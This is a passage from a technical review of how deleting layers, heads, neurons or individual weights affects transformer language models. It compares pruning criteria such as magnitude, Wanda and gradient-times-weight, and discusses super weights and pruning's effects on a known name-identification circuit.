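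The evidence for one general mechanism is still limited. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and tested them on one main task. They attribute to rescaling at most 4.5% of the response they checked, which was the response to a change in one or two neurons. The 30% estimate is a share of a head's direct effect, so the two figures don't directly contradict each other.

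### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, compared deleting a layer with swapping two adjacent layers. They tested both changes at different depths in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, using a million tokens of varied text. The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, but changing the first layer was catastrophic in every model. The middle layers withstood both changes well, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one.

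Swapping two neighboring layers keeps both but changes their inputs. The later layer runs without the earlier one's contribution, and the earlier layer receives a stream that already contains the later one's. The damage is small, which suggests that many neighboring layers don't depend on a strict order. But since each test keeps almost all the layers, we can't tell from good performance after a deletion whether the deleted layer did nothing or other layers duplicate its work.

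Neighboring layers can also partly cancel each other. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between the contributions of adjacent layers. It averaged about −0.2 in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Mistral, while the contributions of layers further apart were perpendicular or pointed in similar directions. The average cancellation is modest, since two vectors of equal length with a cosine of −0.2 have a sum only 11% shorter than two perpendicular ones. But when Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion, so removing a layer also changes what the next layer contributes.

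### Removing repeated layers in Accordion

Accordion, a 24-layer language model with 6 billion parameters, allows a direct test of whether removal effects add up. At its highest setting, each of layers 7 to 18 runs twice in succession, and learned gates scale the second run's contributions. Each run includes attention and a mixture of experts, which is an MLP split into parts, only a few of which process each token.

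Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic-Depth Inference via Fixed-Prefix Layer Looping*, removed the attention and mixture-of-experts contributions of the second run only. The first run of every layer stayed in place, and the model recomputed everything that came later. They measured the increase in loss on 1,800 documents in millinats per token, or thousandths of the usual unit of loss:

| Layers whose second run they removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Joint effect ÷ sum |
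|---|---|---|---|
| 7–9 | 24.65 | 8.07 | 0.33 |
| 10–12 | 19.79 | 3.61 | 0.18 |
| 13–15 | 8.00 | 1.23 | 0.15 |
| 16–18 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 7, 11, 15 | 16.32 | 16.49 | 1.01 |
| 8, 12, 16 | 15.27 | 15.81 | 1.03 |
| 9, 13, 17 | 12.15 | 12.19 | 1.00 |
| 10, 14, 18 | 9.56 | 9.13 | 0.96 |
| All twelve | 53.30 | 13.38 | 0.25 |

The effects of removing layers one at a time add up almost exactly to the effect of removing them together when the layers are spaced four apart, but for three adjacent layers the sum is three to seven times the joint effect.

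In some cases, removing more did less harm. Removing the second run of layer 8 alone did 9.07 millinats of harm, compared with 8.07 for removing the second runs of layers 7, 8 and 9 together. Removing all the second-run mixture-of-experts contributions did 38.23 millinats of harm, but removing the attention contributions as well reduced this to 13.38. The attention contributions were evidently harmful without the mixture-of-experts contributions, as in the cancellation example.

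Correction by the next layer may explain some of this. The second-run contributions of layers 7, 8, 10 and 11 pointed partly against what the following layer wrote in its first run, with cosines of about −0.4. When no layer ran twice, the cosines between neighboring layers' contributions were close to zero. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish that later layers compensate for a removal, because they didn't measure how later contributions changed after one.

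Training may also have played a part. Accordion trained only with the first 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12 layers of this range repeated, so removing one layer's second run usually produces a sequence that never occurred in training, while removing all twelve produces one that did. But this can't be the whole explanation, since removing layers 10–12 or 13–15 also produces an unfamiliar sequence and the joint effect is still far below the sum. Distance between layers isn't the only factor either, because the joint effect was 0.47 of the sum for layers 10 and 11 but 0.97 for layers 9 and 10, and both pairs are adjacent.

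Deleting layers from ordinary models can produce the opposite result. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) reports tests on groups of layers in Qwen3, Gemma and Llama models. Removing two nearby groups together usually did more harm than the sum of the effects of removing each alone, excluding the few groups whose removal alone more than doubled perplexity. The excess shrank as the groups got farther apart and was close to zero beyond about ten layers. In Qwen3-1.7B, the average difference between the joint effect and the sum rose from 21% of the average loss increase when two groups were removed to 50% when six were removed. Accordion kept the first run of every layer, while these models lost the layers entirely, so neither result predicts the other, and one has to measure whether single effects overstate or understate the joint damage.

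### What this means for ranking components

One-shot pruning measures the effect of removing each component from the intact model, then removes the components with the smallest effects. In the backup example, it would remove both A and B. Iterative pruning repeats the measurements after each removal, so after it removed one of the two, the new measurements would show that the other had become essential.

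The single-layer results for LLaMA-2-7B show that the one-shot method can mislead even when most effects are small. For 21 of the 31 layers that Basu and colleagues tested, removal raised the loss by less than 0.09. If these effects added up, removing eight of these layers would raise the loss by less than 0.72, but removing the best set of eight their search found raised it by 0.75. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) reports that removing one layer can change the ranks of the others, and that some layers' ranks change much more than others'. Measuring again after each removal, as Hinostroza and colleagues did when they compared pruning criteria, accounts for these changes.

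But iterative pruning can miss a good set of components to remove if removing each one alone does harm. In Accordion, it would be unlikely to start with the second run of layer 8, even though removing layers 7 to 9 together does less damage. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in GPT-2. The measured effect of one component includes its interactions with others, which can hide or exaggerate its importance. Some mechanisms appear only when components are tested in combination.

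Testing every pair is often feasible. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs, compared with more than 10 million sets of eight. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, interactions between pairs accounted for 52–76% of the departure from additivity when three groups were missing. Interactions among three or more groups mattered more as more groups were removed. Pairwise tests are therefore a useful check, but they don't replace testing the complete set.

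A researcher who already knows some important components can remove them and test everything else again, which takes less computation. Gong and colleagues did this with the three name-mover heads in GPT-2 small. Removing these heads changed the logit difference between the two names by only 0.28, compared with an original difference of 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each of the eleven heads alone.

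To find the backups, Gong and colleagues measured each remaining head's ablation effect with and without the name movers, then ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablation and 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the result depended on which heads were missing, not just on how much the ablation disturbed the model.

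A ranking of components should therefore be reported with a list of which other components were present during the measurements. The same head can correctly rank near the bottom in the intact model and near the top after the name movers are removed.

### Should importance mean effect in the intact model?

One could reply that importance should refer to the intact model, since that is the model people use. On this view, the name movers are important because they supply the right name, and a backup is unimportant as long as it stays dormant. Rushing and Nanda give this view some support. Ablation can create internal states that no real input would produce, and they suggest that repair through normalization is a side effect of the model's mathematics.

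This definition works well for explaining a particular prediction. When A and B each add 3 to the logit difference, it counts both contributions, whereas single ablations scored by accuracy count neither. But "effect in the intact model" is still ambiguous. If P adds $x$ and this causes N to subtract $0.7x$, P's direct effect is $x$ and its total effect is $0.3x$. If Ahmad and colleagues are right that such opposition is present before any ablation, both numbers describe the intact model, and we still have to choose between them.

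The definition also can't support a claim about what the model could do without. Deleting a dormant backup may have no effect at the time, but it can make the next deletion much more harmful. After removing eight layers, the effect that a ninth had in the original model is a poor guide to whether it can be removed too, so its removal has to be tested in the pruned model.

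## From sublayers to individual weights

A removal test can show that a model needs a sublayer without showing which of the sublayer's parameters it needs. One MLP in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model has about 135 million weights, but its contribution at each token is a vector of only 4,096 numbers. Many different sets of weights could produce the same vectors.

### Same output, different weights

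The terms in a sublayer's sum can nearly cancel, whether they come from heads or single neurons. Suppose only two neurons in an MLP are active, with values of 10 and 4, and their output weights for one entry of the contribution are 0.5 and −1.2. The entry is then 5 − 4.8 = 0.2, and zeroing either weight changes it by about 25 times the entry's original size. Weights of 0.02 and 0 would also give 0.2, but then the first weight produces the whole entry and the second contributes nothing.

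The size of a weight can also be a poor guide to its importance. Suppose an attention head's value and output matrices are single numbers, $v$ and $o$, so that for an input $x$ the head writes $o \cdot v \cdot x$. The head writes $2x$ if $v$ is 0.5 and $o$ is 4, and also if $v$ is 50 and $o$ is 0.04. The value weight is the smaller of the two in the first case and the larger in the second, but in both cases zeroing either weight makes the head's output zero. A ranking by size therefore depends on a choice of scale that doesn't affect what the head computes.

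*Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2018) made this argument about convolutional networks, which mostly process images. It traced the assumption to linear regression, where a small coefficient is a fair sign of an uninformative variable only if all the variables are on the same scale. Measuring a length in millimeters instead of meters makes its coefficient a thousand times smaller without making the length less informative. In a deep network, the weights of earlier layers set the scale of each later layer's inputs.

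Ye and colleagues showed that in a network of purely linear layers, one can multiply the weights of every odd layer by a constant and divide those of every even layer by the same constant without changing the output. The weights of the even layers can therefore be as small as one likes. Many convolutional networks also use batch normalization, which brings each channel of a layer's output to a standard size, so multiplying that layer's weights by a constant has no effect. The same is true of the output matrices in a transformer such as OLMo 2, which normalizes each sublayer's output.

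Ye and colleagues also noted that the gradients change in the opposite direction. The product of weight and gradient therefore stays the same, much as the first-order estimate for a contribution does. In the two-number head, with $x = 1$ and a loss that rises by 1 for each unit the head writes, the gradient for $v$ is $o$ and the gradient for $o$ is $v$, so both products equal $ov$, which is 2 in both versions.

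To fix this, they judged each channel by the learned scale factor that follows batch normalization. Because this factor always multiplies a normalized number, its size is comparable across layers. This method doesn't carry over directly to transformers, because LayerNorm and RMSNorm bring the whole vector to a standard size rather than each entry, so a few entries can remain far larger than the rest.

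### Three scores for a single weight

Magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute values, $|W_{ij}|$. It needs no data, which is its main attraction.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced a score that also includes the size of the input. Their method is called Wanda, and its score for the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ is

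$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|$$

where $X_j$ lists the values of input $j$ at every token of a calibration text. Zeroing $W_{ij}$ changes output $i$ at each token by the weight times that token's input, so the score is exactly the norm of the change in the matrix's output. Including the input matters in large language models because a few entries of their internal vectors are about 100 times as large as typical ones. But the score doesn't show whether later layers respond to the change.

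Gradient times weight includes that response. Wang, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Exploring Activation Patterns of Parameters in Language Models*, define a parameter's activation as the change in the model's output $D$ when the parameter becomes zero, and estimate it from the gradient:

$$|D(X, w) - D(X, 0)| \approx \left|w \cdot \frac{\partial D}{\partial w}\right|$$

This is the same kind of first-order estimate as the one for contributions, and it fails in the same ways.

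The three scores can disagree even for a matrix with four weights. Take one token with inputs 10 and 1, and the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 1.0 \\ 0.3 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose that the logit of the right answer rises by 0.1 for each unit of output 1 and by 2 for each unit of output 2. The scores are:

| Weight | Magnitude | Weight × input norm | Gradient × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
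| Input 1 to output 1 | **0.2** | 2 | 0.2 |
| Input 2 to output 1 | 1.0 | 1 | **0.1** |
| Input 1 to output 2 | 0.3 | 3 | 6 |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 0.8 | **0.8** | 1.6 |

Each score picks a different weight as the least important (in bold). Removing the largest weight does the least harm, because its input is small and its output hardly affects the logit. Removing the two lowest-ranked weights would lower the logit by 6.2 if they were ranked by magnitude, by 1.7 if ranked by Wanda's score, and by 0.3 if ranked by gradient times weight. The ranking by gradient times weight is perfect here only because the logit depends linearly on the outputs.

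Wanda compares weights only with others that feed the same output, and removes the same share from each group. On a single token, all the weights in a group have the same downstream sensitivity, so Wanda ranks them the same way gradient times weight would. Over many tokens the rankings can differ, because an input may be large mainly on tokens where the output matters little. Removing equal shares also means Wanda can't remove more weights from outputs the model doesn't need.

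Comparing within outputs also solves the scale problem of the two-number head. Making one row of the value matrix ten times larger multiplies all the scores in that row by ten, which leaves their order unchanged. The matching weights in the output matrix become ten times smaller, but their inputs become ten times larger, so their Wanda scores stay the same. Their magnitudes do change, so magnitude pruning may remove different weights even though the model computes the same function.

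The idea behind Wanda goes back to Optimal Brain Damage, a 1989 method that used second derivatives to estimate how removing a weight would affect the training loss. According to Sun, Liu and colleagues, Wanda does something similar for each neuron separately, but estimates the effect on the neuron's own output instead of the loss. SparseGPT, another recent method, also considers correlations between inputs and adjusts the remaining weights after each removal.

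LLaMA-7B had an average accuracy of 60.0% on seven benchmarks before pruning. With half of the weights in its linear layers set to zero, it averaged 46.9% after magnitude pruning, 54.2% after Wanda and 54.9% after SparseGPT. LLaMA-2-70B averaged 67.1% before pruning, 60.9% after magnitude pruning and 67.0% after Wanda. Half of the larger model's linear-layer weights were therefore unnecessary for these benchmarks, but magnitude was a poor way to identify them.

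### How sensitive whole matrices are

Matrices are an intermediate level between sublayers and single weights. In the study that ranked layers by the growth of errors, Basu and colleagues also compressed one group of matrices at a time and measured the rise in perplexity. They report that with naive pruning, the most sensitive component within a layer was about 600 times as sensitive as the least sensitive one. With Wanda, that ratio fell to between 3 and 7.

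The 600-fold figure appears only in the abstract and conclusion, and the detailed results give different ranges depending on how the matrices are grouped. In GPT-2 small, compressing the value matrices raised perplexity by 741, while compressing the first matrix of the MLPs raised it by 34,396, about 46 times as much. The figures for Wanda are easier to check. When Wanda removed half the weights from one type of matrix in LLaMA-2-7B, the smallest increase in perplexity was 0.04, for the key matrices, which help set attention weights. The largest was 0.28, for one of the MLP's input matrices.

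The most dramatic result came from compressing the first MLP matrix in the first layer of GPT-2 small. Compressing this one matrix out of 468 raised perplexity from 23.0 to 459,927. Compressing the corresponding matrix in any layer from layer 3 on (counting from 0) raised it by less than 4. The compression was severe, since it included a rank-32 approximation of a matrix whose rank can be as high as 768. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified scoring, which used no calibration data, inflated the absolute figures.

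A gentler test gives a different impression of the same matrix. Removing half the weights throughout GPT-2 small raised perplexity from 15.7 to 406.7 with naive pruning but only to 34.6 with Wanda. Leaving the first layer's MLP matrix untouched lowered the Wanda figure to 32.3. The matrix does seem more important than most, but much of the damage from naive pruning comes from removing the wrong weights within a matrix, so not all of it reflects the matrix's importance.

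The ranking of matrices also varies between models. Value matrices were the least sensitive type in GPT-2 and the second most sensitive in LLaMA-2. In Mistral-7B, their rank depended on the pruning method. Basu and colleagues conclude that rules derived from one architecture can harm another, which is hard to reconcile with their own advice to compress key and value matrices first without tuning for the model. A more stable finding is that MLP matrices were more sensitive than attention matrices in GPT-2 small, Qwen3.5-2B and Mistral-7B, with both simplified and proper Wanda scoring.

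Using such a ranking to prune the sensitive matrices in a layer less and the others more raised LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity from 22.3 to 29.1 when 70% of the weights were removed. A stronger version raised it to 63.0. Basu and colleagues attribute this to damage accelerating as a matrix loses more of its weights, so a matrix that works well without half its weights may still need most of the other half.

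### Super weights

Some individual weights matter more than thousands of others together. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found one in the MLP output matrix of layer 2 of Llama-7B (counting from 0) and compared its removal with the removal of 7,000 other weights, chosen for their large magnitude:

| Change to Llama-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks |
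|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| Zero the super weight | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| Zero 7,000 other large weights | 6.08 | 69.2% |
| Zero the super weight but restore the activation it creates | 721 | 50.1% |

Some of the 7,000 weights were larger than the super weight. The super weight is exceptional because it multiplies the very large value of one neuron in the layer, producing a single enormous entry in the MLP's output. Yu and colleagues locate super weights by running one prompt and looking for a layer where both the input and the output of the matrix containing the weight have a spike. The positions of the two spikes give the weight's column and row. Most models they examined had no more than three super weights, and Phi-3-mini had the most, with six.

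The enormous entry is one of the massive activations that can dominate the norm of the residual stream. It stays almost the same size through all later layers. Zeroing the super weight reduced the entry by 75%, and restoring the entry recovered about two-fifths of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect accuracy in other ways. In Llama 2 13B, the super weight is in the MLP of layer 3. Cancedda found that this MLP writes the long vector at the start marker that attracts excess attention. Removing the weight may therefore reduce accuracy partly by disrupting the attention sink.

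Super weights show how unequal the weights in one matrix can be, but, like the vector Cancedda studied, they aren't examples of a small contribution with a large effect. A super weight's effect comes from the product of the weight and its input. Wanda's score takes both into account, whereas magnitude only measures the weight.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removals at the published positions in five models. Zeroing two weights in OLMo-1B raised perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951, a factor of 3,663. It also reduced accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, from 60.6% to 27.0%. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose by a larger factor, to 42,024, but accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

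They also ran 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes. Nine weights did so on every passage, so super weights are unlikely to be an artifact of the prompt used to find them.

In five further models, including Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 9B, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights in the MLP output matrices instead. Perplexity and accuracy hardly changed, though in Qwen2.5-1.5B the weights they removed were larger than the largest ones in OLMo-1B (1.20 compared with 0.83). They conclude that the damage from removing super weights isn't universal. Their test doesn't establish this, because they didn't look for activation spikes in these five models, which may have super weights elsewhere. It does confirm that a weight can be among the largest in a model and have no measurable effect.

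### Important weights and trainable weights

Subramanian and colleagues tested whether adjusting only the few weights that matter most is an efficient way to teach a model a task. They trained between 100 and 8,192 selected weights in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B on ARC-Easy and froze the rest. Accuracy fell to about 25%, the level of guessing, however many weights they trained. Including the neighbors of each selected weight in the matrix, for up to about 36,900 weights in total, didn't help.

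Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices of OLMo-1B raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%, and training a low-rank update to each full matrix raised it to 68.8%. Neither the small number of weights nor the choice of matrix can therefore explain the collapse. Subramanian and colleagues argue that the selected weights are closely coordinated with the rest of their layer, so changing them alone disrupts that coordination. More than a third of the weights changed by over 10% during training.

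The experiment is less specific to super weights than its title suggests. Yu and colleagues identified only two super weights in OLMo-1B, so nearly all of the selected weights must have been something else. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of how the researchers chose them, and the successful control with random weights used only one random seed. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a weight is a good place to change how a model does a task just because removing it ruins the task.

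### General damage and specific damage

Zeroing the super weight of Llama-7B lowered accuracy on all seven benchmarks. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. The damaged model favored common words and punctuation, with "the" becoming about twice as probable and commas about ten times as probable. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, but the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

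The model needs this weight to produce sensible text of any kind, so removing it makes the model fail tests of any particular ability. The result therefore doesn't show that the weight stores the knowledge that winter is cold. Larger components can have the same role. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing 3 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B made the model's output repetitive and uninformative.

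Attributing an ability to a set of weights requires showing that removing them harms that ability much more than others. Wang, Dai and Sui looked for such weights in Llama-2-7B by scoring each weight as its gradient times its value on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), programming problems (HumanEval) and general knowledge questions (MMLU). For each layer, they combined the scores of all its weights into one vector and measured the cosine between the vectors for different inputs. Vectors from different datasets were more similar in the first 12 layers than in later ones. In the later layers, the BoolQ and MMLU vectors were more similar to each other than either was to the HumanEval vectors.

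This suggests that early layers contain more weights that are important for many tasks, and later layers more weights that are important for only some. However, a few very high scores can strongly affect cosine similarity. The second layer's scores were highly similar for every pair of datasets, and this appears to be the layer where Yu and colleagues located Llama-2-7B's super weight. A few weights that are important for every input could produce such a similarity even if most of the other scores differed.

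Wang and colleagues also tested the idea by pruning half the weights of three Llama models with a version of Wanda, calibrating it on either BoolQ or SIQA, a set of questions about social situations. The results only partly supported the idea. Calibrating on BoolQ gave the higher BoolQ accuracy in all three models, but calibrating on SIQA gave the higher SIQA accuracy in only one and tied in another.

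### What pruning does to a known circuit

Stronger evidence that weights can be specific to an ability comes from indirect object identification, the task with two names. Earlier researchers had traced it to 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed heads or MLP neurons from the model, either by the size of their weights or at random, and compared the damage to this circuit with perplexity on simple stories. These are the results for the removal of 30%:

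| What they removed | Perplexity | Logit of right name minus wrong name | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.5 | 2.94 | 94.8% |
| Heads, by weight size | 23.4 | 0.20 | 51.4% |
| Neurons, by weight size | 74.6 | −2.48 | 17.7% |
| Neurons, at random | 102.1 | −0.90 | 35.6% |
| Heads, at random | 140.1 | −0.71 | 36.4% |

Removing the heads with the smallest query weights did the least harm to perplexity but reduced the model's accuracy on names by nearly half. It removed ten of the 26 heads in the circuit. Low-norm heads included a disproportionate number of the heads that deliver the circuit's answer. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed half of all heads by this criterion, the direct contribution of the name movers fell to exactly zero. An engineer judging by weight size and perplexity would have considered these heads among the safest to remove.

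Removing neurons by weight size left all 26 heads in place, but the combined contribution of the name movers to the logit difference went from +3.58 to −1.10. One of them now put 65% of its attention on the wrong name and 5% on the right one. The heads' weights were unchanged, but the residual stream they read from was different. A model can therefore lose an ability even when the weights of the heads involved stay the same. Perplexity was misleading again, since this model had better perplexity than the one with randomly removed heads.

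The cause of the reversal is uncertain. Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe their method as removing the neurons with the smallest input weights, but they attribute the reversal to the loss of the largest neurons, which they say help represent names. The comparison with random removal is also confounded, because random removal took the same share of neurons from every layer and removal by size did not. The results come from 300 artificial sentences and one small model, with no retraining after pruning.

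### Do the features that survive matter more?

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, approached the question with sparse autoencoders instead of a known circuit. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a stream vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. They trained one on the original model and another on the pruned model, and counted a feature as surviving if it had a close match in the other dictionary.

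Rarely active features survived much better than common ones. In Gemma 3 1B, after magnitude pruning removed 30% of the weights, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 14.6% of the most common fifth. This may partly reflect how the autoencoders were trained. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points shared only about 2–4% of their features, so matches depend heavily on the starting point. Rarely active features receive little training, so if both autoencoders in a comparison start from the same random values, these features may match mainly because neither copy has changed much.

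Feature survival also predicted performance poorly. With 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights removed, 66.9% of features survived Wanda pruning and 52.1% survived magnitude pruning, but perplexity was worse after Wanda (822 compared with 333).

To test whether surviving features matter more to the output, Borobia and colleagues removed the 100 best-matched and the 100 worst-matched features one at a time and measured the change in the model's predictions. The average effects of the two groups never differed by more than 1.2%. The researchers conclude that survival doesn't predict causal importance.

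The near-equality may instead come from the test itself. To remove a feature, the researchers replaced the stream vector with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, minus that feature. In Gemma 3 1B, the reconstruction missed about 37% of the variance before they removed anything. Only 64 of the 9,216 features are active at any token, so most removals would have added very little to the effect of the reconstruction error, which is the same for both groups. Running the model on the reconstruction with no feature removed would show how much of the measured effect comes from removing features.
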